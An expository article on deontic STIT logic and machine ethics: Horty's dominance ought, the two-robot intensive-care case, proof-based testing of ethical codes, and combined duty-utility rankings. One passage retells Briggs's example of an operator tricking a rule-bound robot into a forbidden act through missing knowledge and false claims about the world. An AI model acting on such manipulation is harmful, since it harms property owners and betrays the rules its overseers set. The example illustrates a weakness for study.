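No agent can have both a duty to see to A and a duty to see to ¬A. More surprisingly, two different agents can't have conflicting duties either. Suppose that i ought to see to A and j ought to see to ¬A. By the third axiom, i is able to see to A and j is able to see to ¬A. By independence, some world combines these two choices, and both A and ¬A would be true there, which is impossible. A defence lawyer therefore cannot have a duty to secure an acquittal while the prosecutor has a duty to secure a conviction. Anyone who thinks lawyers have opposing duties will have to describe them as duties to argue for a result rather than to secure it.

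Murakami also showed that every consistent formula has a finite model in which all values are 0 or 1, so a computer can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. The axioms stay the same if only those two values are allowed, or if each agent has a separate set of values, but richer scales matter when someone applies the logic to a particular case.

Van Berkel and Lyon argue that two values may be too few once the model includes time. If an agent's earlier choice has ruled out every history with value 1, all the remaining choices are equally good. The agent then has no duties except to see to what is already settled, however much harm it could still prevent. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds discrete time to a logic with a separate obligation operator for each agent. The resulting logic can express duties that persist over time, and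 it is sound, complete and decidable.

Murakami finds that Horty's operator does not differ essentially from standard deontic logic and has the same paradoxes, including the inference from "send the letter" to "send it or burn it". She later proposed an operator that requires the agent's choice to coincide exactly with the worlds where the statement is true. Sending the letter does not count under this operator as seeing to it that one sends or burns it, because burning it would also make that statement true.

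Lyon and van Berkel define permission in terms of obligation in the usual way. Agent i may see to it that A when ¬⊗ᵢ¬A is true, which means A holds in at least one world of at least one optimal choice. A is forbidden to i when ⊗ᵢ¬A is true. Under the original intensive-care values, robot i's only optimal choice is {w1, w3}. Since life support ends in both worlds, keeping it on is forbidden.

This kind of permission is weak because a robot can have it for outcomes it does not control. The medicine is late in w3 and on time in w1, so robot i has permission both for the medicine to be late and for it to be on time, although it controls neither. The formula ¬⊗ᵢ¬[i]A expresses a stronger permission, which requires an optimal choice that guarantees A. In this sense robot i may end life support, but it has no permission concerning the medicine.

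### When no choice dominates

McNamara argues that dominance yields too few duties. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. At any junction, another driver could run a red light and kill you. Staying at home would then have been better, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and you have no duty to keep your promise. The same objection applies to almost any duty that depends on other people's conduct. When nothing dominates, the logic also permits every choice. That seems right for the gamble, but here it permits you to break your promise.

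One reply uses conditional obligation, which Horty's book also covers. In the histories where the other drivers stop at red lights, driving is better than staying at home, so you ought to drive *if* they stop. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) includes such an operator in its version of the logic for self-driving cars. But to get an unconditional duty, you still need the premise that the others will stop.

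Horty also defines an "orthodox" act utilitarianism, which compares choices only in the case that actually occurs. If the other drivers stop, driving is the right choice, but a driver deciding whether to leave home cannot check whether they will.

A threshold can produce obligations without dominance. Nair describes a theory by Sven Ove Hansson that ranks statements and makes A obligatory when ¬A falls at or below a fixed level. If missing the appointment ranks low enough, keeping it is obligatory despite the risk. But it is hard to rank "missing the appointment", since it covers both a dull evening at home and an escape from a fatal crash.

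Horty avoids expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, because he thinks probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other people's choices. McNamara accepts Horty's dominance rule for agents who have no idea what others will do. But people usually know more than that, even when they could not put a number on it. Horty's models do not represent this knowledge, so dominance alone cannot account for ordinary promises.

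### Groups

Horty applies the same procedure to groups. Lyon and van Berkel describe two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a two-lane road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. If every safe outcome has value 1 and every collision 0, the group ought to avoid a collision, since both of its optimal choices do. But Jade's best lane depends on Kai's, so neither of her choices dominates, and the same is true for Kai. Neither has to choose a particular lane, so they can collide even if both fulfil all their individual duties.

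In Lyon and van Berkel's example, British traffic law obliges each cyclist to keep left, which solves the problem. Deriving that duty from a ranking of outcomes is harder, because keeping left dominates only if it is at least as good as keeping right even when Kai is on the right. The ranking would have to rate a head-on collision in which only Kai breaks the law at least as highly as a safe pass in which both cyclists break it. Few people would accept such a ranking, so the duty to follow a convention must come from another source.

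The orthodox version does better, but it still allows the group to do worse than it could. Suppose that passing on the left is worth 10, passing on the right 6 and colliding 0. If both cyclists keep right, each acts rightly given what the other does, because changing lanes alone would cause a collision. But if both had kept left, the outcome would have been worth 10. Horty proves, however, that whenever a group acts rightly by the orthodox standard, so does each of its members. He also formulates a version of rule utilitarianism that, roughly, requires each person to do their part in the best pattern of choices open to the group. Under that rule, both cyclists should keep left.

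Bartha objects that Horty's results about groups depend on assuming that everyone has the same values. That assumption rules out a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. He proposes letting values differ between agents and allowing some outcomes to be incomparable. Murakami found that letting values differ between agents leaves the axioms of individual duty unchanged.

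### What the agent will do later

The last difficulty concerns the agent's own future choices, over which possibilists and actualists disagree. The man in Zimmerman's wedding case could accept the invitation and behave well, but if he accepted, he would in fact behave badly. Suppose that accepting and behaving well is worth 2, declining 1, and accepting and behaving badly 0. When he answers, accepting may lead to 2 or 0 and declining leads to 1, so neither choice dominates and the procedure gives him no duty either way. It treats his later behaviour like the coin in the gamble, although he controls it.

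The final chapter of Horty's book sketches how to extend his theory to sequences of choices. If the man compares complete plans, "accept and then behave well" has the highest value, 2, so he ought to accept, as possibilists believe. An actualist could instead remove the histories in which he behaves well, since he will not bring them about. Accepting is then worth 0 and declining 1, so he ought to decline. But Horty's branching time does not justify the premise that he will not behave well. When the man answers the invitation, he behaves well in some histories and badly in others, and nothing yet settles which one is actual.

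Lou Goble's 1990 logic, which Nair presents in simplified form, does supply that premise. It ranks worlds by how good they are and by how similar they are to the actual world. A is obligatory when the most similar worlds where A is true are all better than the most similar worlds where A is false. The logic gives both actualist verdicts: the man ought to accept and behave well, but it is false that he ought to accept.

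Goble's logic is much weaker as a result. Nair extends the story to cover how the man behaves if he stays away. Accepting and behaving well is worth 4, staying away and behaving well 3, accepting and misbehaving 2, and staying away and misbehaving 1. If he in fact stays away and behaves well, he ought not to accept, because accepting would lower the value from 3 to 2. But he also ought to accept and behave well, so he has two duties that he cannot fulfil together. Goble's logic rules out a conflict only when a statement and its own negation are both obligatory.

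If the man instead stays away and misbehaves, he ought to accept, because accepting would take him from 1 to 2. His obligation therefore depends on what he actually does, which Nair finds at least initially strange. Murakami's axiom ◇⊗ᵢA → □⊗ᵢA rules out this dependence for the dominance ought, so adding Goble's actualism to Horty's logic would mean giving up that axiom.

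## Testing ethical codes by proof: two robots in intensive care

A hospital can write its rules down directly, rather than derive duties from a ranking of outcomes, and then check whether following them leads to a good outcome. Bringsjord and colleagues devised the intensive-care case and used it in 2006 to show how to check this with logic. In their plan, robots take only actions proven to be permissible. Human overseers must first choose an ethical code, and this test helps them choose.

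### Four codes and four outcomes

As before, p means "robot i ends H1's life support" and q means "robot j delays H2's medicine". Each code's name also stands for the statement that the code is in force. In this section, O is the name of a code, not the operator "it ought to be that".

| Code | Formulas | Duties under the code |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → ⊗ᵢp | Robot i ought to end the life support. |
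| J* | J* → J and J* → ⊗ⱼq | The same, and robot j ought to delay the medicine. |
| O | O → ⊗ⱼ¬q | Robot j ought to see to it that the medicine is not delayed. |
| O* | O* → O and O* → ⊗ᵢ¬p | The same, and robot i ought to see to it that it does not end the life support. |

Bringsjord and colleagues describe J as a very harsh utilitarian code and O as closer to common sense. J and O each cover only one robot, and J* and O* extend them to the other. (In the paper's English paraphrase of J*, robot i has the duty to delay the medicine, but in the formula robot j has it.) A real code would classify every action open to the robots.

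Four axioms then link the robots' actions to graded outcomes, listed here from best to worst.

| World | Axiom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| w2 | ([i]¬p ∧ [j]¬q) → (+!!) | both patients are well looked after |
| w4 | ([i]¬p ∧ [j]q) → (−) | H1 lives, H2 is in pain |
| w1 | ([i]p ∧ [j]¬q) → (−!) | H1 dies, H2 gets the medicine |
| w3 | ([i]p ∧ [j]q) → (−!!) | H1 dies, H2 is in pain |

Each grade is a simple statement that is true or false at a world. Bringsjord and colleagues avoided numbers because they did not want to suggest that only a utilitarian could grade the outcomes.

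The last premise is that the robots fulfil their "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent when the agent also ought to see to it that it has that obligation. In symbols, the premise is ⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢA → [i]A for robot i, and likewise for robot j.

### A proof and a countermodel

A code passes the test if the premises and the statement that the code is in force together entail (+!!), meaning that (+!!) is true in every model where they are all true. A proof shows that a code passes, and a countermodel shows that it fails. An unsuccessful search for a proof doesn't show that the code fails, because a longer search might find one.

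Bringsjord and colleagues report that O* passes and leave the proof to their readers. It can go as follows:

1. Suppose that O* is in force.
2. O* → O gives O, and O → ⊗ⱼ¬q then gives ⊗ⱼ¬q.
3. O* → ⊗ᵢ¬p gives ⊗ᵢ¬p.
4. In Murakami's axiom system, an agent's duties are the same in every world of the moment, so they are settled. Agents also ought to see to whatever is settled. Therefore ⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢ¬p and ⊗ⱼ⊗ⱼ¬q, which makes both obligations stringent.
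5. The robots fulfil their stringent obligations, so [i]¬p and [j]¬q.
6. The first outcome axiom gives (+!!).

O fails because it contains no rule for robot i, and the same four worlds are enough for a countermodel. Let a world have value 1 if H2 gets the medicine on time and 0 otherwise. Robot j then ought to give the medicine on time, as O requires. Robot i's two choices are equally good whatever robot j does, so robot i has no duties except to see to what is already settled. Let the actual world be w1, where robot j gives the medicine and robot i ends H1's life support. O is in force and both robots have fulfilled all their duties, but the outcome is (−!) rather than (+!!).

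J and J* fail for a different reason. They require the harm. Under the utilities Baniasadi and colleagues assigned to this case, robot i ought to end the life support and robot j ought to delay the medicine. If both do what they ought to, the actual world is w3. J and J* can both be in force there while (+!!) is false, so this one model refutes both codes.

The test shows that O* is the only one of the four codes that guarantees the best result. Bringsjord and colleagues go too far in concluding that this result "can be obtained only if" O* is operative. Under O, robot i might still keep the life support on, since nothing in the code requires it to do otherwise.

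Passing the test is also worthless if the code contradicts itself, because contradictory premises entail everything. A code that combined J with O* would oblige robot i both to end the life support and not to end it. It would pass the test, but one could also prove that it leads to the worst outcome. So anyone who uses the test needs to check separately that the code has a model. O* has one, in which the worlds are ranked by their grades and w2 is the actual world.

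### The proof system

Bringsjord and colleagues implemented the example in Athena, an interactive proof system written by Arkoudas. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) explains that Athena encodes the axioms and inference rules of Murakami's deduction system for Horty's logic, but not the logic's models of choices and worlds. A proof in such a system is like a program that returns the theorem if every step is correct. Users can also send questions to automatic theorem provers and model finders, and use the answers in their own reasoning.

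The proofs use natural deduction, in which one makes an assumption and works out what follows, as in the six steps above. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that non-specialists can hardly read. Bringsjord and colleagues reject resolution because they want human overseers to be able to follow a robot's reasoning.

Readers without Athena can check the example in an ordinary first-order theorem prover by turning the operators into functions and adding a predicate T for "is a theorem". Robot r1's duty under O* then becomes T(o(r1, n(term))), where o stands for "ought to see to", n for "not" and term for ending the life support.

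A working system would need far more than this example's dozen or so premises. Besides the code, it would include general truths, such as the fact that "later than" is transitive, and local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues estimate a total of no more than four million formulas, and argue that provers could already handle sets of that size quickly enough. But they also admit that more expressive logics are slower to reason with. Even Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans, is beyond the logic of the hospital example. They formalize part of it as follows:

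∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊗ₓ¬p))

Here p ranges over all states of affairs, so the formula means that every robot ought to prevent every state of affairs that would injure a human. The hospital example needs formulas about only two particular robots and two particular actions.

If the automated methods reach no verdict, the robot has to stop and consult humans. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, a set of slides on the same project, Bringsjord (2006) explains that machines are "such dim reasoners" that they need this help. A computer can in principle decide whether any formula of Murakami's logic is a theorem, but Lyon and van Berkel did not publish the first proof-search procedure that does this for deontic stit logics until 2024. Their algorithm checks for loops so that the search always ends.

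Stopping to ask is not always a safe default. If robot j suspends its work while the overseers deliberate, H2's medicine will be late, which O forbids.

### The assumption that robots do their duty

Bringsjord and colleagues say that if O* is operative, "neither robot can perform a misdeed". This depends on the assumption in step 5 of the proof that the robots carry out their stringent obligations. Step 4 works for any obligation, so every obligation in Murakami's logic is stringent, not just the especially serious ones. The assumption therefore amounts to ⊗ᵢA → [i]A, meaning that the robot does everything it ought to do.

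They suggest that logic alone can establish this assumption, because the formula has the same form as ◇□A → □A, a known theorem of modal logic. However, the formula is not a theorem of Murakami's system. Ranking the worlds by their grades gives a countermodel, in which robot i ought to keep the life support on but ends it in w1.

Another problem with making the assumption an axiom is that the robots would then fulfil their duties in every world of the moment. Since the duties are the same in all those worlds, it would be settled that the life support stays on, and robot i would never have had the choice of ending it. It is better to treat the assumption as a premise about what these robots will in fact do.

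The proof shows that the outcome will be the best one if the robots obey O*, so engineers have to make sure they do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that control through deontic logic will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless it is part of the operating system. A prover that runs as one program among many may be unable to stop another program from moving the robot's arm.

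### The same codes in the Hyper prover

In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014), Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg tested the four codes again with Hyper, an automatic theorem prover. They used standard deontic logic instead of Horty's because they considered the two not essentially different. In standard deontic logic, the duties in O* mean that in every ideal world robot i does not end the life support and robot j does not delay the medicine.

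Hyper tests entailment by checking whether a set of statements is satisfiable, meaning that some model makes them all true. To test whether premises entail a conclusion, one adds the conclusion's negation to the premises. If the resulting set is unsatisfiable, there is no countermodel, so the entailment holds. Furbach and colleagues therefore added two statements to the rules and outcome axioms: that O* is in force, and that (+!!) is false in at least one ideal world.

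Suppose these were all true at some world w, and let v be an ideal world where (+!!) is false. By the duties in O*, robot i does not end the life support in v and robot j does not delay the medicine. But the outcome axioms also hold in v, so (+!!) is true there. This contradiction means the set is unsatisfiable, so O* guarantees the best outcome. The argument needs the outcome axioms to hold in v as well as in w. Furbach and colleagues ensured this by adding a second copy of each axiom, prefixed with the obligation operator.

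If O replaces O*, the contradiction disappears, because O does not exclude an ideal world where robot j gives the medicine on time and robot i ends the life support. Further tests with J and J* also found no guarantee, so Hyper's results agree with those from 2006.

Before running Hyper, Furbach and colleagues translated the problem into description logic, a family of languages for defining classes of things, such as people whose children are all doctors. To translate deontic logic, they treated worlds as the things and replaced "child of" with "ideal world of", written r. The rule for code O becomes ¬O ⊔ ∀r.¬q, which describes a world where either O is not in force or every ideal world is without a delay. The requirement that every world have an ideal world becomes ⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤.

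A second translation turns these formulas into if–then clauses. Hyper tries to build a model of the clauses step by step, and branches whenever a clause allows several alternatives. It closes a branch that contains a contradiction, and if every branch closes, the clauses have no model. Hyper took 0.048 seconds on the O* test, or about 2.6 seconds including the translation. Pellet, an existing reasoner for description logic, reached the same result in about 2.5 seconds. Because both programs started from the same description-logic formulas, their agreement supports Hyper's calculation but not the choice of formulas.

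The new result also differs in meaning from the old one. It shows that the best outcome ought to come about, meaning that it holds in every ideal world. The proof requires no assumption that the robots obey, because everyone fulfils their duties in ideal worlds by definition. But for that reason the result doesn't imply that the best outcome will occur. The simpler logic also has no stit operator, so it can't distinguish a duty not to end the life support from a duty to make sure nobody ends it.

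Hyper can also check whether a code contradicts itself. In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon (2014) gave it a version of Chisholm's paradox in which someone ought not to steal, ought to be punished only if he steals, and does steal. Hyper showed that their formalization was inconsistent. A similar test detects redundant rules by replacing a rule with its negation. If the result is unsatisfiable, the rule follows from the others.

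### Objections to the method

Which code wins depends largely on how the outcomes are graded. If we rank worlds by the four grades, keeping the life support on dominates ending it, and giving the medicine on time dominates delaying it. Horty's procedure then produces exactly the duties in O*. Anyone who accepts the grading therefore already has a reason to prefer O*.

A utilitarian who cares most about the five people on the waiting lists could instead rank w1 highest, since in w1 those five get H1's organs and H2 still gets the medicine. No single one of the four codes guarantees w1, but J and O together do, and the proof of this would be just as valid as the one for O*.

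The formulas that describe the case are also incomplete, because they omit the five people on the waiting lists mentioned in the story. A proof from these formulas cannot account for those people's deaths or show that the modeller left them out.

Dyoub and colleagues object that deontic logics suit ethical systems with well-defined permissions and prohibitions, but not systems that judge actions by their consequences. This is doubtful as a general claim, because Horty's logic derives obligations from the value of outcomes, but it is a fair criticism of the test. Even the "utilitarian" code J simply gives robot i a duty to end the life support, without deriving it from any comparison of lives. Dyoub and colleagues also argue that people need explanations as well as verified behaviour before they can justifiably trust a machine. A readable proof can partly explain robot j's action by tracing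 it to a rule in O, but it gives no reason for having that rule.

The robot may also have false or incomplete information. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down someone else's red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight. The robot obeys and knocks the tower down, because its programmer never told it what going straight would do.

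Once the programmer has fixed this, the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, or that the owner has given the tower away. A version of the robot that disbelieves its operator after any forbidden order resists these tricks, but it also stops listening to people who gave the order by mistake. In the same way, robot i could prove that it must keep H1 alive and still unplug a cable without knowing that the cable powers the life support.

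Bringsjord and colleagues argue that proofs deserve more trust than trials. They also point out that programmers can reuse much of their work on one logic for the next, and they predict standard software libraries for ethical reasoning. In his slides, Bringsjord goes further and calls logic "our only hope", though in the paper he and his colleagues allow that another approach might succeed. Briggs gives a reason to keep running trials even where proofs are available: a robot has to recognize the cable before any rule about life support can guide it, and no proof from the ethical code can show that the robot will do so.

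## Combining duty and utility in one ranking

A hospital might see merit in both the utilitarian and the deontological view of its two robots. Baniasadi and colleagues designed a logic called E-STIT for such cases. They argue that either theory alone can recommend actions that human values do not justify, so they rank the worlds once by utility and once by duty, merge the two rankings into a single ethical order, and apply Horty's obligation operator to that order.

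### Merging the two rankings

E-STIT starts from these values for the intensive-care case:

| World | What happens | Utility | Duty rank (4 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | H1's life support ends, H2 gets the medicine on time | 0.5 | 2 |
| w2 | H1's life support stays on, H2 gets the medicine on time | 0 | 4 |
| w3 | H1's life support ends, H2's medicine is late | 1.5 | 1 |
| w4 | H1's life support stays on, H2's medicine is late | 1 | 2 |

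Worlds with fewer harms have a higher duty rank, and w1 and w4 tie because each contains one harm. Killing H1 therefore ranks as no worse than leaving H2 in pain, which few deontologists would accept.

In the formal definition of the ethical order, one world is at least as good as another if it is at least as good by duty *or* at least as good by utility. It is strictly better if the reverse does not also hold, so both rankings must place it strictly higher. That never happens here, because w1 and w4 are equal by duty and the two rankings differ on each of the other five pairs. All four worlds therefore tie, every choice is optimal, and neither robot has any duty except to see to what is already settled.

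Baniasadi and colleagues' examples follow a different rule, which they describe in words. The modeller puts one ranking first and uses the other only to break its ties. They compare this to a sick pupil whose school requires her to sit an exam while her mother requires her to stay at home. When the two conflict, she follows the one she believes more. (One sentence in their paper says that a robot favouring deontology would start from utility, but the examples and the summary have it start from duty.)

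Putting duty first gives the order w3, w1, w4, w2, from worst to best. This matches the printed order and the grades that Bringsjord and colleagues gave the four outcomes. But the reason w4 ranks above w1 is strange. Duty leaves the two worlds tied, so utility decides. w4 has the higher utility because, in the model, the money saved on H2's medicine is worth 2 and the organs from H1 are worth 1, not because H1 survives in it. If the organs counted for 5, the utility of w1 would rise to 2.5 and w1 would outrank w4.

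### From worlds to choices

To rank choices, E-STIT compares every world of one with every world of the other. The better choice must be at least as good each time and strictly better at least once. With the order w3, w1, w4, w2, the rule gives these results:

- Robot i can keep the life support on, which leads to w2 or w4, or end it, which leads to w1 or w3. Both w2 and w4 outrank both w1 and w3, so robot i ought to keep the life support on.
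- Robot j can give the medicine on time, which leads to w1 or w2, or delay it, which leads to w3 or w4. Giving it on time is not better, because w4 outranks w1. Delaying it is not better either, because w2 outranks both w3 and w4. Both choices are optimal, so robot j has no duty to give the medicine.

Baniasadi and colleagues nevertheless state that giving the medicine on time is robot j's better choice. This follows from Horty's case-by-case comparison, but not from their own definition. Giving the medicine on time improves the outcome from w3 to w1 if robot i ends the life support, and from w4 to w2 if robot i keeps it on.

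The utility tie-breaker removes robot j's duty to relieve H2's pain, although it was meant to refine the duty ranking. By the duty ranking alone, w1 and w4 tie, so every world with the medicine on time is at least as good as every world with the medicine late. Robot j then ought to give the medicine even by E-STIT's own comparison. If the organs counted for 5, so that w1 outranked w4, robot j would regain its duty, but robot i would lose the duty to keep H1 alive.

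Case-by-case comparison avoids these results because it never compares w1 with w4, which differ in what both robots do. The tie-breaker then does not change anyone's duties, so the combined theory gives the same verdicts here as the duty ranking alone.

| Ranking | Robot i, comparing every world with every world | Robot j, comparing every world with every world | Both robots, case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
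| Duty alone | keep life support on | give the medicine | keep life support on, give the medicine |
| Duty first, utility for ties | keep life support on | no duty | keep life support on, give the medicine |
| Utility first | no duty | delay the medicine | end life support, delay the medicine |
| Better by either ranking | no duty | no duty | no duty |

Utility has no ties in this case, so putting it first gives the same verdicts as using it alone. The different utilities in the program listing do not affect the duty-first order, because w4 still has a higher utility than w1.

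### Running the model in IDP

Baniasadi and colleagues implemented E-STIT in the IDP knowledge-base system. De Cat, Bogaerts and colleagues (2014), in *Predicate Logic as a Modelling Language*, explain that a theory in IDP is "a bag of information" about how things could be, not a program that someone can run. The system can use the same information for several tasks.

The E-STIT knowledge base has three parts. The vocabulary declares the kinds of objects (agents, worlds, moments and formulas) and the relations between them. The theory contains definitions that apply to every case, including the truth conditions of the operators. The structure records the facts of one case, such as which worlds belong to each choice and how each world ranks. Formulas are objects in the knowledge base, just as robots are, so "formula A is true at world w" is an ordinary first-order statement about a formula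 and a world.

Baniasadi and colleagues describe three tasks, or forms of inference:

- *Model checking* takes a theory and a complete structure and determines whether the structure satisfies the theory.
- *Model expansion* takes a theory and a partial structure, in which some facts are unknown. It fills the gaps so that the theory holds, or reports that this is impossible.
- *Querying* takes a structure and a condition and returns everything in the structure that meets the condition.

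Checking and querying take polynomial time. Deciding whether an expansion exists is in NP, so a proposed solution is quick to check but may be slow to find. These tasks are decidable because the model is finite, whereas first-order logic in general is undecidable.

For the intensive-care case, the modeller supplies the choices and the two sets of ranks. Model expansion then computes which choices are optimal and which of the listed formulas are true at each world. A user can then ask whether a formula such as "robot j ought to delay the medicine" is true at w1. Model checking could also have caught the mistake about robot j, because a structure that combines the order w3, w1, w4, w2 with the claim that giving the medicine is the better choice does not satisfy the printed definition of "better".

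Baniasadi and colleagues leave reasoning from cases with missing facts to future work. A later version of the system has tools for this. *Interactive configurator with FO(·) and IDP-Z3* (Carbonnelle, Vandevelde and colleagues, 2022) describes "propagation", which finds whatever stays the same however the gaps are filled. A hospital unsure of its utilities could leave them blank and ask which duties hold regardless. With duty first and case-by-case comparison, both robots' duties would hold for all utility values. With E-STIT's own comparison, neither would, because robot j loses its duty if w4 has the higher utility and robot i loses its duty if w1 does.

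IDP-Z3 can also explain a result by finding a minimal set of facts and rules that contradicts the result's negation. For robot i's duty, the explanation would have to include the utilities of w1 and w4, so an overseer could see that the duty depends partly on the price of a painkiller.

### A fire alarm and an oncoming bus

In Baniasadi and colleagues' second example, a robot looks after an elderly woman at home. A fire alarm goes off just as her medicine is due, although there is no visible sign of fire. Late medicine could lead to a heart attack, and a late call to the fire brigade could cost everyone in the house their lives. The robot has three choices, each with two possible worlds. (The numbering of the worlds starts afresh.)

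| Choice | Worlds and utilities | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine | w1: 2, w2: 1 | highest |
| Call the fire brigade, then fight the fire | w3: 3, w4: 2 | middle |
| Do something unrelated | w5: 0, w6: 0 | lowest |

When the ranking puts duty first, both medicine worlds outrank both fire-brigade worlds, so the robot ought to give the medicine. The robot is the only agent, so there is just one case and the two ways of comparing choices agree.

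By utility alone, the robot ought to call the fire brigade, since the worst result of calling (2) equals the best result of giving the medicine (2). Baniasadi and colleagues say that one could easily treat the call as the best choice instead. But if utility comes first and duty breaks its ties, w1 moves above w4, because giving the medicine ranks higher on duty. Calling is then no longer better than giving the medicine, and the robot may do either. As in the intensive care example, adding the second theory removes a duty that the first would impose alone. The formal "or" definition gives the same result here. Both rankings place the unrelated activity last, so it is the only choice ruled out.

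Baniasadi and colleagues describe the duty-first result as giving the woman her medicine first and then checking on the fire. But the model has a single moment and three mutually exclusive choices, so the ranking shows which one to pick, not what order to do them in. The most sensible plan is probably to phone the fire brigade and then fetch the medicine, though it is not one of the three choices.

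The third example comes from Noah Goodall's work on crashes involving automated vehicles. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a single-vehicle crash. It can hit the bus head-on, or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus returns to its own lane.

| Choice | Utility | Duty |
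|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | 3 | middle |
| Hit the bus head-on | 2 | lowest |
| Squeeze past on the right | 1 | highest |

The car ought to leave the bridge if utility comes first, and to squeeze past if duty does. Neither ranking contains a tie, so the theory in second place has no influence. The example therefore only shows a modeller choosing between the theories, although it is meant to show how E-STIT combines them.

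The utilities are also hard to understand. Squeezing past the bus ranks below a head-on collision, even though it might avoid the crash altogether. Baniasadi and colleagues explain only why leaving the bridge is better than hitting the bus. Squeezing past is worth considering because the bus might move back, but each choice contains a single world, so the model cannot represent that uncertainty.

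The formal "or" definition also fails to produce a proper ranking here, because "at least as good as" is not transitive. Leaving the bridge ties with squeezing past, and squeezing past ties with the head-on collision, because the rankings disagree about each pair. But both rankings place leaving the bridge above the head-on collision. The definition still rules out the head-on collision with the bus and allows the other two choices.

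This example also involves a duty that arises after something has gone wrong, as in Chisholm's puzzle. Baniasadi and colleagues write it as a conjunction, in which the car sees to a crash and at the next moment it ought to leave the bridge. A conditional would be more natural, but they note that the ordinary "if–then" of logic does not capture this kind of duty, and they leave Horty's conditional obligation for later work.

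### Keeping the rankings separate

Merging two rankings conceals any conflict between them. Another approach is to record both duties. Standard deontic logic rules this out, and simply dropping its ban on conflicting obligations is not enough. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, gives the derivation that causes the trouble:

1. Suppose that A and ¬A are both obligatory.
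2. Two obligations combine into one, so A ∧ ¬A is obligatory. This principle is called aggregation.
3. A contradiction implies every statement, so A ∧ ¬A implies B, whatever B is.
4. Whatever an obligatory statement implies is also obligatory, so B is obligatory. This principle is called inheritance.

A single normative conflict therefore makes everything obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion. Yet such conflicts seem commonplace, as Goble (2009) remarks in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*. A logic that allows them has to block one of the steps in this derivation.

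Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, blocks the second step by using several rankings at once. Each represents a separate normative standard, such as federal law or the rules of a game. Within a single ranking, A is obligatory when some world makes A true and every world at least as good as that one makes A true as well. For a finite ranking that compares every pair of worlds, this means that A holds in all the best worlds. Goble then defines two kinds of "ought":

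- A is obligatory in the *indefinite* sense when at least one ranking makes it obligatory.
- A is obligatory in the *core* sense when every ranking makes it obligatory.

In the intensive-care case, w3 is best by utility and w2 is best by duty. In the indefinite sense, it therefore ought to be that H1's life support ends, and it also ought to be that it stays on. This conflict does not make everything obligatory, because no single ranking makes it obligatory that the life support both ends and stays on. In the core sense, neither outcome is obligatory. But both robots do harm in w3 and neither does in w2, so both rankings make it obligatory that H1's life support ends if and only if H2's medicine is late. This is an odd result for the core sense, since no sensible hospital would adopt such a rule.

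E-STIT's "or" definition seems to rest on a misreading of this approach. Baniasadi and colleagues cite Goble's earlier paper, *Multiplex semantics for deontic logic* (2000), and report that Goble interprets obligation through the union of all the rankings, but Goble evaluates each ranking separately and merges only the verdicts. Taking the union of the two intensive-care rankings leaves the robots with no duties, while evaluating the rankings separately preserves both sides of the conflict. Goble's operator does not mention agents, but a modeller could apply Horty's dominance ought to each ranking in turn. Robot i would then have a duty to end the life support under the utility ranking and a duty to keep it on under the other.

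Giving up aggregation also blocks some good arguments. One is that if Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and ought not to fight, then he ought to perform alternative service. This inference fails for the indefinite sense of "ought" because the premises may come from different standards. Smith might fight in the best world by the state's standard, but do neither in the best world by his church's standard. Goble's axioms restore the inference if at least one premise is obligatory in the core sense. The conclusion is then obligatory by whichever standard supports the other premise.

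Conflicts can also arise within a single ranking. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp officer forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. If saving the son and saving the daughter are equally good, Goble's definition obligates her only to save one or the other. If the two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, she is obligated to save the son and also obligated to save the daughter. The logic can therefore distinguish a free choice between equally good options from a tragic conflict of obligations.

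Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. *Modal Extensions of CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics* (2026) calls a dilemma genuine when neither of its obligations is defeasible, so that both still hold after everything relevant has been considered. Opponents argue that the usual deontic principles are intuitively correct and that a genuine dilemma would contradict them. But someone who is more certain that Sophie faces a genuine dilemma than that aggregation holds can reject aggregation instead.

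Another response is to block the third step of the explosion with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. This works only for some forms of negation. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) examines a system in which a statement and its weak negation can both hold without explosion, while the strong negation behaves classically. The system can represent a dilemma stated with the weak negation. But if forbidding something means that its strong negation is obligatory, the explosion returns, and the system cannot represent a strong dilemma such as Sophie's. Paraconsistent logics also tend not to support the argument about Smith because, as Wright points out, most of them lack the rule that derives "serve" from "fight or serve" and "not fight".

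### Conflicts that an authority has to settle

Even if a logic allows conflicting duties, a robot that has them must still choose what to do. Goble partly solves this by ranking the standards themselves. B is at least as obligatory as A when, for every standard that requires A, a standard of equal or higher priority requires B. If the hospital gives duty priority over utility, keeping H1's life support on is more obligatory than ending it. This is the result the duty-first version of E-STIT was meant to produce, and it doesn't require a merged ranking. However, ending the life support remains obligatory in the indefinite sense.

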